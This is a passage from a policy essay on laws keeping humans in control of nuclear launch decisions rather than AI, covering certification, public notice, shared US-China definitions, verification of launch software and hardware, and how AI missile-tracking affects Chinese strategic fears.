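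The officials might sign a hollow certificate, as Reagan arguably did before the anti-satellite test of 1985, or they might not know what a contractor had connected. An independent test before each signature would help with the second problem. Congress could also withhold funds until it receives the letter. The Senate bill already does this for an overdue missile strategy, withholding 15 percent of the Air Force secretary's travel budget until the service delivers it.

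Notice of any change would be just as valuable. A law could require the Pentagon to publish, 90 days ahead, any new rule or legal opinion that changed how it applied the ban. Drafters should require notice to the public rather than to Beijing because, after Open Skies, a duty to inform a foreign government would invite the objection that only the president conducts diplomacy. Public notice would also be in line with the 2025 UN resolution, which the United States voted against and which urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming human control.

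Governments also need to agree on what the words mean. After the May summit, China and the United States both spoke of "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* explains that they define it differently. Even American news coverage has confused the texts on nuclear AI. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* presented Section 1638's rule on human action as the policy Biden and Xi had agreed on in Lima. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Section 1638 covers carrying out that decision. A Chinese analyst who relied on that article would think the law protected more than it does.

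China led the group that produced a glossary of nuclear terms for the five recognized nuclear powers in 2015, so an exchange of definitions would have a precedent. Negotiators might get further with examples than with definitions. Each side could take a short list of imaginary systems, such as software that launches on a preset condition or a model that ranks options, and mark which ones its own rules forbid. The answers would show where the two sides' rules differ, and neither side would have to describe a real system. This could be done in the new dialogue, which Bessent said he expected to cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

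Lonergan argues that such steps are best judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. An exchange of definitions could succeed by that standard without proving that anyone complies.

A more ambitious approach would be for China and Russia to each enact a similar ban. American supporters could then answer the complaint that Congress had restrained only its own side, and the bans would not need a reciprocity clause like the one that ended the 1992 test law. But a statute in Beijing or Moscow would add less to a leader's promise than an American one would. The full session of China's National People's Congress has never voted down a bill, and Russia's parliament took less than a month in 2023 to revoke its ratification of the test ban treaty after Putin raised the idea. Matching laws would still give officials in all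 three countries an order to obey and let them compare the texts.

Technical verification would give rivals the strongest reassurance, but it is the hardest kind to arrange. Inspectors under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the details. Inspectors checking software would need to see the details, but reading the code might show them how to attack it, and the owner could change it the next day.

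A government could publish a digital fingerprint of its launch software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. If the government later showed outsiders the code, they could check whether it matched the fingerprint. They would still not know whether that code was running on the launch machines, or whether another program could send the launch order.

Physical safeguards are easier to demonstrate. If a launch needs two officers to turn switches that no computer can operate, inspectors could examine the switches without seeing any code. Such inspections suit land-based missiles better than submarines, which rely on staying hidden. They also can't show how much the officers relied on a machine's advice. A law requiring such hardware would at least give a rival something to inspect.

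### Launch, or finding the other side's missiles

Beijing may care much more about American AI that helps find China's truck-mounted missiles. Gillibrand's proposed ban on nuclear targeting would have covered that use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 mobile missiles and each has a 90 percent chance of surviving an American first strike. About 90 would survive, and if American defenses could stop 25 of them, about 65 would get through. If better tracking cut the survival rate to 30 percent, about 30 would survive and only 5 would get through. In both cases, the president rather than software would have made every decision.

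A ban on machine launch does not change this calculation. It might even seem irrelevant to a Chinese planner, who worries more about a deliberate American attack that succeeds than about an attack no American ordered. Pakistan raised a similar concern when it objected that the UN resolution left out risks beyond command systems. Russia has a much larger arsenal and more submarines, so better tracking of trucks threatens it less, but it has long feared a strike that destroys its leaders and their communications.

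China does have reason to care about accidents. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, it warned of strategic miscalculation, escalating conflicts and damage to strategic stability. A mistaken American launch would kill as many people as a deliberate one, and CCTV's interest in the misidentified ship suggests the danger is easy to explain to a Chinese audience. A law that rivals could check would help most with the fear of accidents.

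The two fears also affect each other. If China's leaders expect to lose most of their missiles in a first strike, they have a reason to launch on warning, before American weapons arrive, and to let software speed up the decision. An American law could keep a person in charge of American launches while American targeting software made China's leaders less willing to wait for a person to decide on theirs.
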